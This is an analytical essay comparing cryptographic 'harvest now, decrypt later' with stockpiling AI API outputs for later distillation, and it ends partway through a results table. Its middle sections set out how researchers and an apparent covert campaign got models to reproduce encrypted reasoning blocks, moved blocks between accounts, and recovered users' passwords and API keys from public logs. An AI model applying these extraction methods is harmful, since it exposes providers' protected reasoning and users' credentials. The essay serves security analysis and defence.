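# Harvest now, distil later: whether stored outputs of a frontier AI model can be exploited by future systems, and what API policy can do about it

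## Storing encrypted data to read later, and training a model on another model's outputs

"Harvest now, decrypt later" means recording encrypted data today to read it once somebody can break the encryption. The collector needs no codebreaking ability when recording the data, and the owner may never learn that a copy exists. The US National Security Agency's guide *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gives the practice as one of two reasons for replacing much of the encryption now in use.

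Companies that sell access to advanced AI models face a different kind of copying called distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Customers collect these outputs through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to a model and receive its answers, and they can keep the outputs indefinitely. The cryptographic case raises the question of whether outputs stored today could have extra value for future AI systems. This could be called "harvest now, distil later", but the phrase has no established use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), a catalogue of distillation methods from an industry body of AI developers, covers the bulk collection of outputs for training but mentions neither the phrase nor any plan to wait before using them. How useful the analogy is depends on how closely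 the two practices match.

### How the recording works

The typical collector of encrypted data is a state agency. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza et al., 2026) describes one that taps backbone fibre cables or obtains traffic at servers, then keeps the recordings for decades while it waits for a quantum computer that can decrypt them. Passive tapping sets off no alarm and leaves no forensic trace.

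A secure web connection has two stages, and the recording captures both. First, the browser and the server, which share no secret beforehand, exchange messages from which each computes the same key. This exchange uses public-key cryptography, which relies on problems that are easy to create but extremely hard to solve, such as factoring a very large number or finding a discrete logarithm. The browser and server then encrypt the content with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt.

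Quantum computers threaten the first stage, the key exchange, far more than the second, the cipher. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm would let a large enough quantum computer solve both factoring and discrete logarithms efficiently. Its operator could compute the key from the recorded key exchange and decrypt everything that followed, without attacking the cipher. Only Grover's algorithm helps against the cipher, and in the simplest accounting it cuts a search through 2^128 keys to about 2^64 steps. On that basis ISC2, a professional association for cybersecurity, considers AES unsafe with 128-bit keys and safe with 256-bit keys. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda disagrees about 128-bit keys in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (2026). The steps of Grover's algorithm have to run one after another, and Valsorda calculates that a machine limited to 2^64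 sequential operations, roughly what present computers get through in a decade, would need a circuit of size 2^106 to search a 128-bit key space. ISC2 offers no calculation to set against this, and the key exchange remains the collector's target whichever of them is right.

The amount of traffic an attacker can read by breaking one key depends on the protocol. In an older mode of TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, every session relied on the server's single long-term key, so anyone who recovered that key could read all of them. Current versions generate fresh keys for each session, so the attacker must repeat the quantum computation each time. Blanco-Romero and colleagues tested the rest of the attack on their own recorded traffic. They simulated the quantum step by modifying standard software to log the temporary private keys that a quantum computer would recover. They then gave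 those keys and the recorded packets to a program, which rebuilt the session keys for every protocol they tried. The experiment does not show when a capable quantum computer will exist, but such a machine is all that an attacker with recorded traffic still needs.

Storing encrypted traffic to read later makes sense if capturing it is cheap, its contents stay valuable, and decrypting it eventually becomes possible.

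Blanco-Romero and colleagues found that the cost of storage is trivial for a state. The price of archiving a petabyte has fallen by about 95 per cent since 2010. Their model leaves out the cost of getting access to the cables, which may well be the harder part. ISC2 points out that most data stays useful for only a limited time. Stolen payment card numbers expire within three to five years and passwords should change sooner, but a foreign government may still want a diplomatic message after twenty years, and health data can matter for as long as the patient lives.

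It is uncertain when the stored data will become readable. In surveys cited by Blanco-Romero and colleagues, experts estimate that this will happen between 2030 and 2040. Google has sharply cut its estimate of the quantum computer needed to break a common type of key, and another group has estimated that as few as 10,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could be enough. Following these estimates, Valsorda now argues for finishing the switch to new encryption by 2029.

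Decrypting stored data may not require a quantum computer. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses would let someone decrypt recorded traffic. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards, the replacement algorithms published by the US standards institute NIST. Three days earlier, the NSA had called for a faster move to those replacements, saying that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

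### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the urgency into one line:

x + y > z

Here x is the data's shelf life, the number of years it must stay secret; y is the migration time, the number of years an organisation needs to replace its encryption; and z is the number of years until somebody can break the old encryption. A file sent under the old encryption t years from now must stay secret until year t + x. The last such file is sent when the migration ends, in year y, so it must stay secret until year x + y. If x + y is greater than z, some data sent before the migration ends will become readable while it still needs to be secret.

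In a hypothetical example, a 35-year-old patient's medical record should stay private for 50 years (x), the hospital network needs 8 years to change its encryption (y), and a quantum computer will be able to break the current key exchange in 12 years. The sum of x and y is 58, far above 12. A record sent today becomes readable in year 12, with 38 years of required secrecy left. One sent on the last day of the migration becomes readable four years later, with 46 years left. A faster migration protects only records not yet sent. Even if y were zero, 50 would still exceed 12, and anything an eavesdropper had already recorded would still become readable in year 12. *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to set a deadline for each item by subtracting its secrecy period from the machine's arrival date, which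 puts the deadline for this record 38 years ago.

By contrast, no payment card number becomes readable before it expires. A shelf life of 4 years plus the same 8-year migration comes to 12 years, and the encryption is not broken until year 12. If the break came in year 10 instead, only the cards sent in the last two years of the migration would be exposed.

Of the three quantities, defenders control only y, and the recent policy changes all affect it. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a US executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, that Google aims for 2029, and that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their migration forward to the first half of 2027.

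Shelf life nevertheless matters most in the formula. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) measures the harvesting risk and the ordinary risk of a breach in the same unit, money lost per year of delay, and applies the method to four public systems under assumed parameters. The harvesting risk changed which system to fix first only where data had to stay secret for decades. The arrival date of the quantum computer mattered much less than how much value flowed through a system and how much of it was new each year. This matters for model outputs, which are unlikely to hold their value for nearly as long as a diagnosis.

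### Distillation

Distillation began as a way to make large models smaller. In 2018 Google presented BERT, a language model that was useful but expensive to run, and the next year other developers distilled it into a smaller version, DistilBERT. Quanta Magazine noted that the classic form of the method requires access to the internals of the teacher, the model being distilled.

The reason lies in how language models produce text. They generate one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and before each token they compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes the traditional method as training the student on that whole distribution. Suppose that after the words "take this tablet with" the teacher gives "food" a probability of 60 per cent, "water" 30 and "milk" 10. Training on probabilities adjusts the student so as to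 make this quantity as small as possible:

−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is smallest when the student's percentages match the teacher's, so one example conveys all three figures.

Training on text provides less information per example, because the collector sees only the token that the teacher happened to produce. If that token was "food", training minimises −log q("food"), and that example alone pushes the student towards treating "food" as certain. Over many sampled answers, these pushes average out to the teacher's probabilities, but it takes many outputs to convey the information in a single set of probabilities.

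Most of what people now call distillation is of this poorer kind. According to LawAI, the term has come to include prompting an advanced model and refining another model on the prompts and outputs, along with the advanced model's written reasoning where available. The usual training method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. Developers also use advanced models as judges to score a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning, where the student tries a task repeatedly and is rewarded for good attempts. An archive of outputs cannot replace the judge, because the judge has to score attempts made after those outputs were stored.

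A company may distil its own models, and the licence of an openly published model may permit others to distil it. The Frontier Model Forum reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for collecting outputs covertly or indirectly, often against the provider's terms of use, to replicate the teacher's capabilities. The Forum's main worry is that the student acquires the abilities without the safety measures. Distillation is widespread. According to LawAI, Elon Musk acknowledged in testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent.

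### What an API returns

Current models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This reasoning trace is the most valuable training material a provider produces because it contains the steps as well as the result, and the Frontier Model Forum calls it a prime target. Providers therefore mostly hide it. Customers receive three kinds of data, which Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers using Claude models, describes in detail.

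The first is the answer, in plain text. The second is a reasoning summary, which is a separate model's shortened account of the trace. Anthropic's newest models leave this field empty by default, so customers have to request the summary. No setting returns the trace itself. The third is an encrypted reasoning block, which Anthropic's API labels a "signature" and which contains the complete trace. When a conversation continues, or when the customer's program returns the result of an outside tool the model called, the program sends the block back unchanged. Anthropic's server then decrypts it so that the model can resume from its earlier reasoning. Customers pay for every token of the hidden trace whether or not they see a summary.

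OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Its API shows none of its models' reasoning, which runs from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. On request, OpenAI returns the reasoning in encrypted form, for customers who do not want the company to store their conversations. Developers can also ask for log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Saving these gives a collector some of the information from inside the teacher that classic distillation uses and that an archive of text alone lacks.

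What an archive may contain has changed as API output formats have changed. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full thinking. Anyone who saved the older model's outputs therefore has full, readable traces, which the API does not supply for the later models.

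The encrypted blocks accumulate on customers' own machines because the provider sends them there, so nobody has to intercept traffic to obtain them. In *Does the responses API need reasoning summary from previous calls?*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer who requests encrypted reasoning and includes reasoning from previous calls in new ones asks whether the encrypted part can be sent back without the summary. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna checked the session logs that Anthropic's coding tool had saved to disk and found a 600-character signature with no text beside it, for which Anthropic holds the key.

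### The two patterns side by side

| Element | Harvest now, decrypt later | Stored model outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Collector | Usually a state agency on the line between two other parties | A customer of the provider, sometimes a covert one |
| Choice of material | Whatever traffic passes | Answers to prompts the collector wrote |
| Main cost | Access to cables or servers | API fees |
| What the archive holds | Ciphertext and the recorded key exchange | Prompts, answers, summaries, encrypted reasoning blocks |
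| Readable on the first day | Only the outward pattern of the traffic | Everything except the encrypted blocks |
| Event the collector awaits | A break of the key exchange | None for the answers; a way to open the blocks |
| What erodes the value | The secret expires | Better models and better training data appear |
| What the defender can still change | The encryption of future traffic | The form of future outputs |
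| Harm to the defender | Lost confidentiality | A lost lead, and copies without safeguards |

The two cases are most alike in that neither defender can take back data already sent. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) describes harvested ciphertext as exposed from the moment it is transmitted, even though it is exploited only later. Similarly, a provider that hides its model's reasoning traces today can't protect the ones it sent out in full last year.

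The analogy fails on its central point, however, because the customer can read an API's answer on delivery and start training a model on it the same day. In Mosca's terms, z is zero for the answers, so the inequality holds for any output that has value and no longer separates urgent cases from others. Someone holding ciphertext has to wait, but a developer holding model outputs has good reason to use them immediately, since the student model gains most while the teacher is still ahead of it.

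A model's answer also loses much of its value as training data once a better model can answer the same question, whereas a better hospital doesn't make an old diagnosis any less private. If an output stays useful for two years, the provider needs six months to change its formats, and a quantum computer is ten years away, then the last output sent in the old format would stop being useful in 2.5 years, well before the computer exists. Nobody would store encrypted blocks for that long. These figures are also assumptions, but the useful life would have to be several times longer to reverse the result.

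A developer might also keep an archive for a more ordinary reason, which is a shortage of chips. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on the computing power available to train it, so a developer might store outputs until it has more. This would only delay a gain that was available from the start. "Harvest now, distil later" describes something distinctive only if the passage of time itself increases what can be gained from the archive.

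### What waiting could still add

Time could add something in three ways, each with its own weak point.

Somebody may later open the encrypted blocks. Here the cryptographic pattern applies almost literally, since the collector holds ciphertext whose contents are worth more than anything readable around it. But Shor's algorithm may be of no help. The provider both locks and unlocks the block, so it has no need to agree on a key with anyone, and a symmetric cipher would be enough. If providers use one, the more plausible routes are a stolen key or a fault in how the provider's own servers handle returned blocks, and neither has to wait for new hardware. (An outsider who records the connection between a customer and the API is in the ordinary harvesting position, with the key exchange as the target.)

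Later methods may also extract more from readable text. A student model trained today learns from an answer roughly as it stands, while a better technique might work out the reasoning that led to it, or pick out the few thousand examples that teach the most. This would resemble decryption, except that the amount people can extract would rise gradually instead of all the text becoming readable on a single date. Many different lines of reasoning end in the same answer, so the text alone is not enough to determine which one the teacher followed. This limit matters if the aim is to recover the teacher's actual reasoning, as a codebreaker has to recover the original message, but a developer can make do with any reasoning that trains a student equally well.

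The remaining possibility is that a later, stronger model may still learn from an old archive. Of the three, this is the least like cryptography, because in cryptography progress on the reader's side can only help. A student that has overtaken its teacher may learn nothing new from the archive, and may pick up the teacher's mistakes. An archive also permits only off-policy distillation, which trains the student on text the teacher has already written. On-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's fresh attempts, stops when the provider withdraws the model. However, a weaker teacher may have solved problems or covered subjects that the stronger student has not, and the archive keeps those results after the teacher has gone.

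## Encrypted model reasoning that was stored and later read

In the summer of 2026, a team of security researchers and the operators of a set of customer accounts each read encrypted reasoning blocks in bulk without breaking the encryption. OpenAI partly attributed the accounts to a Chinese competitor. Both groups exploited how freely providers' services accepted blocks that customers sent back.

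### Why providers give customers the blocks

A language model retains nothing between requests, so it needs its earlier reasoning back to continue a task. The provider could store that reasoning on its own servers, but this adds cost and complexity, and some customers forbid it from retaining their data. Sending the customer an encrypted copy to return with the next request avoids both problems. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, add that the encryption stops competitors from collecting the reasoning to train on. It also stops customers from rewriting the reasoning to steer the model, because each block carries an authentication code that stops matching if the contents change.

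Providers have not published the details of the encryption, but the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) worked out some of them in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. The encrypted blocks grew when the model thought for longer, and the API rejected any block whose ciphertext Green had altered. Green guesses that OpenAI's blocks follow Fernet, a public format that uses AES with a 128-bit key. The layout of Anthropic's blocks suggests either AES in another mode or the ChaCha cipher. These ciphers are all symmetric, so if Green is right, Shor's algorithm would not decrypt the blocks.

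Both companies' APIs did accept unaltered old blocks out of order, in a different session and even from a different customer's account. OpenAI's also accepted blocks made by a different model, while Anthropic's models were more selective. Green concluded that each provider was "probably using a single global key" for all its customers. This matters most to customers who pay for zero data retention. The provider stores none of their reasoning, but one key, which Green believes rarely changes, can decrypt every copy the provider has sent out.

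Green also tested whether a model reads a block from elsewhere. In one session, a model reasoned about a social security number. Green moved the resulting block to a new session on another account, and the number appeared in the answer although nobody had asked for it. But when Green told a model to keep something secret, it mostly did, even after the block was moved. Green never managed to extract protected reasoning, and published the results on 29 May 2026 partly so that others could try.

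Neither company treated the report as urgent. OpenAI called it unreproducible, and Green's scripts arrived too late to change its assessment. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in reusing blocks, though it might add a warning to its documentation. Green still advised both companies to stop blocks from working outside the session and account that produced them.

### Secrets in published session logs

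By early July, Panfilov and colleagues had got models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write out the contents of encrypted blocks in plain text.

They then applied this to blocks that other people had published. Developers who work with AI agents often post complete session logs, including the encrypted blocks, on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code and data. The team read 315,320 blocks from 6,708 public logs. A language model that checked the results for private information flagged 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys (codes that give a program access to a service). Of the logs, 328 (4.9 per cent) contained at least one flagged item.

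The people who posted the logs could not check the blocks. But the totals overstate what these people exposed, because they include benchmark sessions in which researchers had given the model an invented person's details, including a passport and payment card. In logs from real users, the team found 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses. On a wider count that adds a third category of private information, the real users' blocks contained 704 sensitive items, all but 64 of which also appeared in the visible conversation.

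Only those 64 items add to what the logs already exposed. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier sessions. Others may have been in the visible text until the user deleted them before posting, which did not change the encrypted copy. Asking the agent to remove secrets could also put them in the encrypted blocks, because the model reread the conversation and listed in its hidden reasoning what it had to remove. In one log, a coding agent wrote out the API keys that had to be removed before the user could publish a repository.

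The team had no original traces to compare with its results, so it compared the length of each recovered trace for 120 programming problems with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported. For most problems the two were close, which suggests that little was missing but can't establish that every word was right. The 640 items that also appeared in the visible conversations are stronger evidence, since a model that was making things up would be unlikely to produce a real user's password. The other 64 can't be checked in this way.

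The recovered traces also showed how much a reasoning summary can differ from the reasoning. On one competition geometry problem, the summary from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 described a step-by-step calculation with triangles. In the recovered trace, the model recognised the problem and stated the answer before trying to derive it. Full traces are generally better training material than answers alone, but not all of them are easy to use. OpenAI's models more often wrote theirs in a clipped shorthand that people struggle to follow.

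Recovering 10,000 long traces from an archive in this way cost only about $720 in API fees, according to Panfilov and colleagues. If the blocks came from public logs, somebody else had already paid for the reasoning, and the provider would see nothing unusual when monitoring its most advanced model because the reader never had to query that model.

This is the closest documented match to "harvest now, decrypt later" for model outputs, since the blocks sat in public archives until somebody found a way to read them. But nobody appears to have planned it. The developers' software saved the blocks along with everything else.

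### The campaign OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a group of customers who extracted protected reasoning from its models. The activity began in the first week of July. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, it grew slowly until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation completely, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The prompts seen on 24 and 25 July averaged only four per user, which would have made any single account hard to notice.

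OpenAI stated that the operators had manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning in a readable form. It said they had not broken its encryption or got into a database, and had no direct access to stored conversations. The statement about the encryption is consistent with what Green and Panfilov's team found, but it is a narrow assurance, because the reasoning still reached people it was supposed to be hidden from.

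OpenAI was more cautious about who was responsible. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, and said it was unclear whether the rest was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to give more detail, citing security. The claim may well be true, but outsiders cannot test it.

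Panfilov and colleagues tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. They started its reasoning with the first 1 per cent of a recovered Claude trace and let it write the rest. On 29 of 30 problems, its visible answers moved closer to Claude's wording, while a comparison model's barely changed. They stress that this can't prove Moonshot trained on Claude's reasoning. The result also can't show who was behind the July accounts.

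The campaign also fits the harvesting pattern less well than the public logs do, because the operators generated the reasoning and had it read back within the same few weeks, with no sign that they were waiting for anything.

### How providers closed the route

Someone who has recorded encrypted web traffic can work on the copy in private, and the owner of the data can't interfere. But whoever read the reasoning blocks in July 2026 didn't have the key and needed the provider's server to decrypt every block, so the provider could log the request, refuse it or ban the account.

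The providers used that control. All of them acknowledged the report from Panfilov and colleagues, who then found their attacks no longer worked. OpenAI banned the accounts it had identified and tightened sign-up and network monitoring. Johnson reports that it also fixed the fault that had let people carry encrypted data from one conversation to another. OpenAI's API now also discards reasoning when a customer edits an earlier message, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

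This reverses the role of time in Mosca's inequality. Recorded web traffic becomes readable once somebody can break the key exchange, and it stays readable, whereas the reasoning blocks were readable only until the providers fixed the fault. About two months passed between Green's post and the end of the campaign against OpenAI, and anyone who kept an archive through that period without opening it missed the chance to read it. A collector who depends on the provider's service is therefore better off reading everything immediately.

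The fix may not be permanent. Panfilov and colleagues point out that a model can only use its earlier reasoning in decrypted form, so someone who can get the model to repeat that reasoning can bypass the encryption, however well designed it is. They call the encrypted blocks "semi-hidden" at best and advise customers never to treat them as a safe place for confidential data.

### Blocks issued before the fix

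A provider can restrict new blocks to one customer and one conversation, but it can't add this restriction to blocks already stored on other people's computers. Those older blocks contain nothing that identifies the customer or conversation they came from, so the server can't distinguish a legitimate owner from someone who copied the block from a public log.

Panfilov and colleagues see no remedy for old blocks except retiring the keys that protect them and refusing to decrypt anything made under a retired key. This could stop some honest customers from resuming paused tasks, so the team suggests a limited period in which the provider accepts both old and new blocks and reissues old ones to customers who can prove that the session was theirs. Johnson's account of OpenAI's measures doesn't mention retiring keys. As long as a provider accepts its old blocks, a new fault in the service could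 make them readable again.

Panfilov and colleagues write that retiring the keys would make the published blocks permanently undecodable. This is true for anyone who needs the API to decode them, but a retired key still exists until the provider deletes every copy, and a thief who obtained a copy could decode the old blocks without the API.

A leaked key would allow almost exactly the original "harvest now, decrypt later" attack. Anyone holding an archive could decrypt it offline, and the provider could neither detect nor stop this. If Green is right about the single global key, one leak would expose the stored reasoning of every customer of that provider. The older mode of TLS had the same weakness. Current versions fix it by discarding each key when the session ends, but a provider of reasoning blocks can't do that because it has to decrypt a block whenever the customer returns it, which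 may be weeks later.

It can still limit the damage. Suppose a provider accepts blocks for 90 days, switches to a new key every month and deletes each key once the last block made with it has expired. A thief who copied all its keys on one day could open about four months of blocks. If the provider had used the same key for two years, the thief could open two years of blocks. Separate keys for each customer would reduce the exposure further. Each of these measures either shortens the time customers have to resume old work or complicates the provider's systems, and the provider has to decide how much of that its customers will tolerate.

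A break of the cipher itself looks much less likely than a leak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. The attack affects no system in use. Ciphers are built with spare rounds to absorb this kind of progress, though AI models are now contributing to it.

Providers could also keep the reasoning on their own servers and send the customer only a random reference number, as Panfilov and colleagues propose. An archive of these numbers would be worthless, even to someone with the provider's keys. However, the provider would have to pay for the storage and would hold data that some customers have asked it not to keep. It could instead delete the reasoning after each turn, but the model would then have to work out its approach again.

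### Recorded API traffic

An eavesdropper who records the traffic between a customer and an API and later breaks the key exchange can read the customer's prompts and documents and the model's answers. The hidden reasoning would still be unreadable to the eavesdropper, as it is to the customer, because the provider encrypted it under its own key before sending it.

Intercepting encrypted traffic and storing it to read later is a poor way to get data for training a rival model. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, using ordinary APIs, cloud services, resellers, and premium subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers. Such buyers choose the questions and get the answers immediately, while an eavesdropper gets only the answers to other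 people's questions and may have to wait years to read them.

Buying a subscription doesn't give access to what other customers send the model. Companies send models their source code, contracts and patient records, and an agent working on a company's systems may also handle passwords. The public logs, which people had chosen to publish, contained credentials, and Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more.

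The difference in shelf life supports the same conclusion. Suppose a provider changes its encryption six months from now and somebody can break the old key exchange four years from now. Answers that stay useful for two years will be worthless as training data by then. But a design document that must stay secret for ten years, sent on the last day of the old encryption, will become readable six and a half years too early.

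The December 2026 statement by Anthropic and OpenAI makes the four years in this example less certain. The companies wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed", so traffic recorded long before the discovery is also affected. They named no algorithms, but they recommended moving to the post-quantum standards, which replace current methods of key exchange and digital signatures with ones based on different mathematics. The weaknesses are therefore probably in those current methods. If so, recorded connections are at greater risk than the reasoning blocks, which appear to rely only on symmetric ciphers.

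Both companies now plan to finish their own migration several years sooner than they had expected, with critical systems finished first. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards meant to stop their models from helping develop similar attacks. Three days earlier they had joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which backed the US government's call for everyone to migrate as soon as possible. Many customers reach AI models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the safety of their traffic also depends on those connections.

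Anthropic and OpenAI didn't mention traffic that somebody may already have recorded, and their migration can't protect it. A provider also can't secure new connections alone, because the customer's software has to support the new key exchange too. Customers who sent passwords or API keys over older connections can replace them now, before anyone can read the recordings, but they can't do the same for a patient's records.

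## Rebuilding hidden reasoning from stored answers and summaries

Even if providers close every route into their encrypted blocks, customers still hold prompts, answers and reasoning summaries in plain text. An archive of this text becomes more useful over time only if later methods can turn it into better training data. Two research groups tested one such method in 2026. They had a second model write out full reasoning to fit each answer and summary, then trained a student model on the result.

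Panfilov and colleagues, whose own method recovered the original wording, call rebuilt traces of this kind "surrogate approximations". Being approximate is not a drawback if these traces train a student model as well as the originals would.

### Rebuilt traces before and after reinforcement learning

In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) started with open-weight models so they could compare rebuilt traces with the real ones. Their teacher was a Qwen2.5 model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. It had 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, whose count is a rough measure of a model's size), and the student, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, had 3 billion.

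The teacher solved about 8,000 maths questions. Another model shortened the teacher's traces to summaries that named each step and the key results but left out the full derivations, roughly as a commercial API does. A third model, the expander, then expanded each summary back into a full solution. It was no larger than the student and had no special training for the task.

One copy of the student learned from the real traces and another from the rebuilt ones. Both then went through reinforcement learning on the same questions. The table gives the percentage of problems each solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on the harder Minerva and MATH500.

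| Training of the Llama student | GSM8K | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Rebuilt traces | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Rebuilt traces, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

After distillation alone, the student with rebuilt traces trailed on every test, which would have suggested that summaries protect the teacher fairly well. After reinforcement learning, the two students were level on the harder tests, and both scored about five points higher than a student trained only with reinforcement learning. The difference on MATH500 means little in either direction, because the test has 500 questions and chance alone can shift a score near 20 per cent by almost two points.

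On GSM8K, the student trained on rebuilt traces scored 12 points lower than the other student, and lower even than the one that had never seen the teacher's work. Javaheri and colleagues give most weight to the harder tests, arguing that a rival would copy a teacher for the problems its own model can't solve. That is reasonable, but the rival would also have to recover the lost performance on GSM8K. In the experiment, a second round of distillation and reinforcement learning on harder questions recovered it.

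Two control experiments show where the gain came from. When the expander wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, its traces did not help the student after reinforcement learning, so the useful information came from the teacher. When the student trained directly on the summaries, it improved at first but lost the improvement during reinforcement learning, so the stored text gave a lasting benefit only after the expander had rewritten it.

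### Why distillation prepares a model for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can only reward correct attempts, so a question that the student gets wrong every time teaches it nothing. What matters beforehand is therefore how often the student gets a question right at least once in several tries. Researchers call this pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

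pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a student model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts and gets 8 attempts at each of 8,000 such problems. Its pass@8, the chance that at least one of the 8 attempts is correct, is then 0.08 per cent, so only about 6 of the problems will produce a correct attempt to learn from. If distillation raises its success rate to one in 100 attempts, pass@8 rises to 7.7 per cent and about 620 problems will produce a correct attempt. A test of the student's ordinary accuracy, pass@1, would barely show the change, because pass@1 has risen only from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent.

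Javaheri and colleagues measured this by drawing 256 answers to each question from each model. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more when k was large. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy. Averaged over the three tests, the Llama student reached 19.8 per cent with distillation on full traces, 24.3 per cent with reinforcement learning and 30.5 per cent with both.

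They offer an explanation, which they call speculative. Training on text minimises −log q, where q is the probability the student gives to the teacher's text. Because −log q grows without limit as q approaches zero, training pushes the student to give some probability to every approach the teacher used, though this also introduces some new mistakes. Reinforcement learning does not penalise the student for neglecting a correct approach as long as another one works, so it narrows the student's output to whatever already succeeds.

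On this account, a rebuilt trace only has to help a model occasionally solve a problem it would otherwise always fail, and reinforcement learning then raises the success rate. Javaheri and colleagues saw a similar recovery in a student model trained on outputs they had deliberately degraded. The method requires a way to check answers automatically. An archive can help with this, since its prompts can serve as exercises and its stored answers as the key. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* lists generating tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning among the aims of the campaigns the company has seen.

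### The test on commercial models

Javaheri and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the answers and summaries that three commercial APIs return, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 as teachers. For Claude and GPT-5 mini, they also obtained the full traces with a variant of the method Panfilov's team had used on encrypted blocks. Google had already blocked that method, so the Gemini result has no full-trace baseline and has to be interpreted in light of the other cases.

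After reinforcement learning, students with rebuilt traces again did about as well as students with full ones. The Llama student had averaged 29.1 per cent with full traces from Claude and 28.8 per cent with those from GPT-5 mini. On GSM8K, rebuilt traces from GPT-5 mini and Gemini again left the student somewhat less accurate than full ones did, while rebuilt traces from Claude left it more accurate.

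However, these questions were easy for the teachers. Half of Claude's traces were 175 tokens or shorter, about a paragraph, so there was little to leave out of a summary. When Claude's reasoning effort was set to its maximum, the median rose to 430 tokens, and the full traces then trained a slightly better student. On hard problems the traces are far longer, and a summary of a few hundred words has to omit most of the reasoning.

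The positive results also come from a single student model. Qwen2.5 students ended up the same after reinforcement learning whether they had first trained on full traces, rebuilt traces or nothing. Gemma-2B and Falcon3-3B performed too poorly at the outset to be useful. Javaheri and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5 models improve under reinforcement learning for reasons largely unrelated to what they are learning, which would make them poorly suited to this test. Even so, positive results from one student are limited evidence for a general claim about what summaries reveal.

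### Training a model to do the rebuilding

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, had earlier put more work into the expander and used no reinforcement learning. They trained it to reconstruct an open model's publicly readable reasoning traces from the questions, answers and summaries, then applied it to the outputs of another model whose reasoning was hidden.

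To check the result, the researchers first used DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model, as the teacher. With an expander trained on a much weaker model, the rebuilt traces were about 81 per cent as long as R1's real ones and overlapped moderately with them in wording. The more important test used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces the researchers couldn't see. The table shows how a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored on MATH500, on JEEBench (science and maths questions from an Indian entrance examination) and on LiveCodeBench (programming). The weak open model is a 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1.

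| Training of the Qwen student | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
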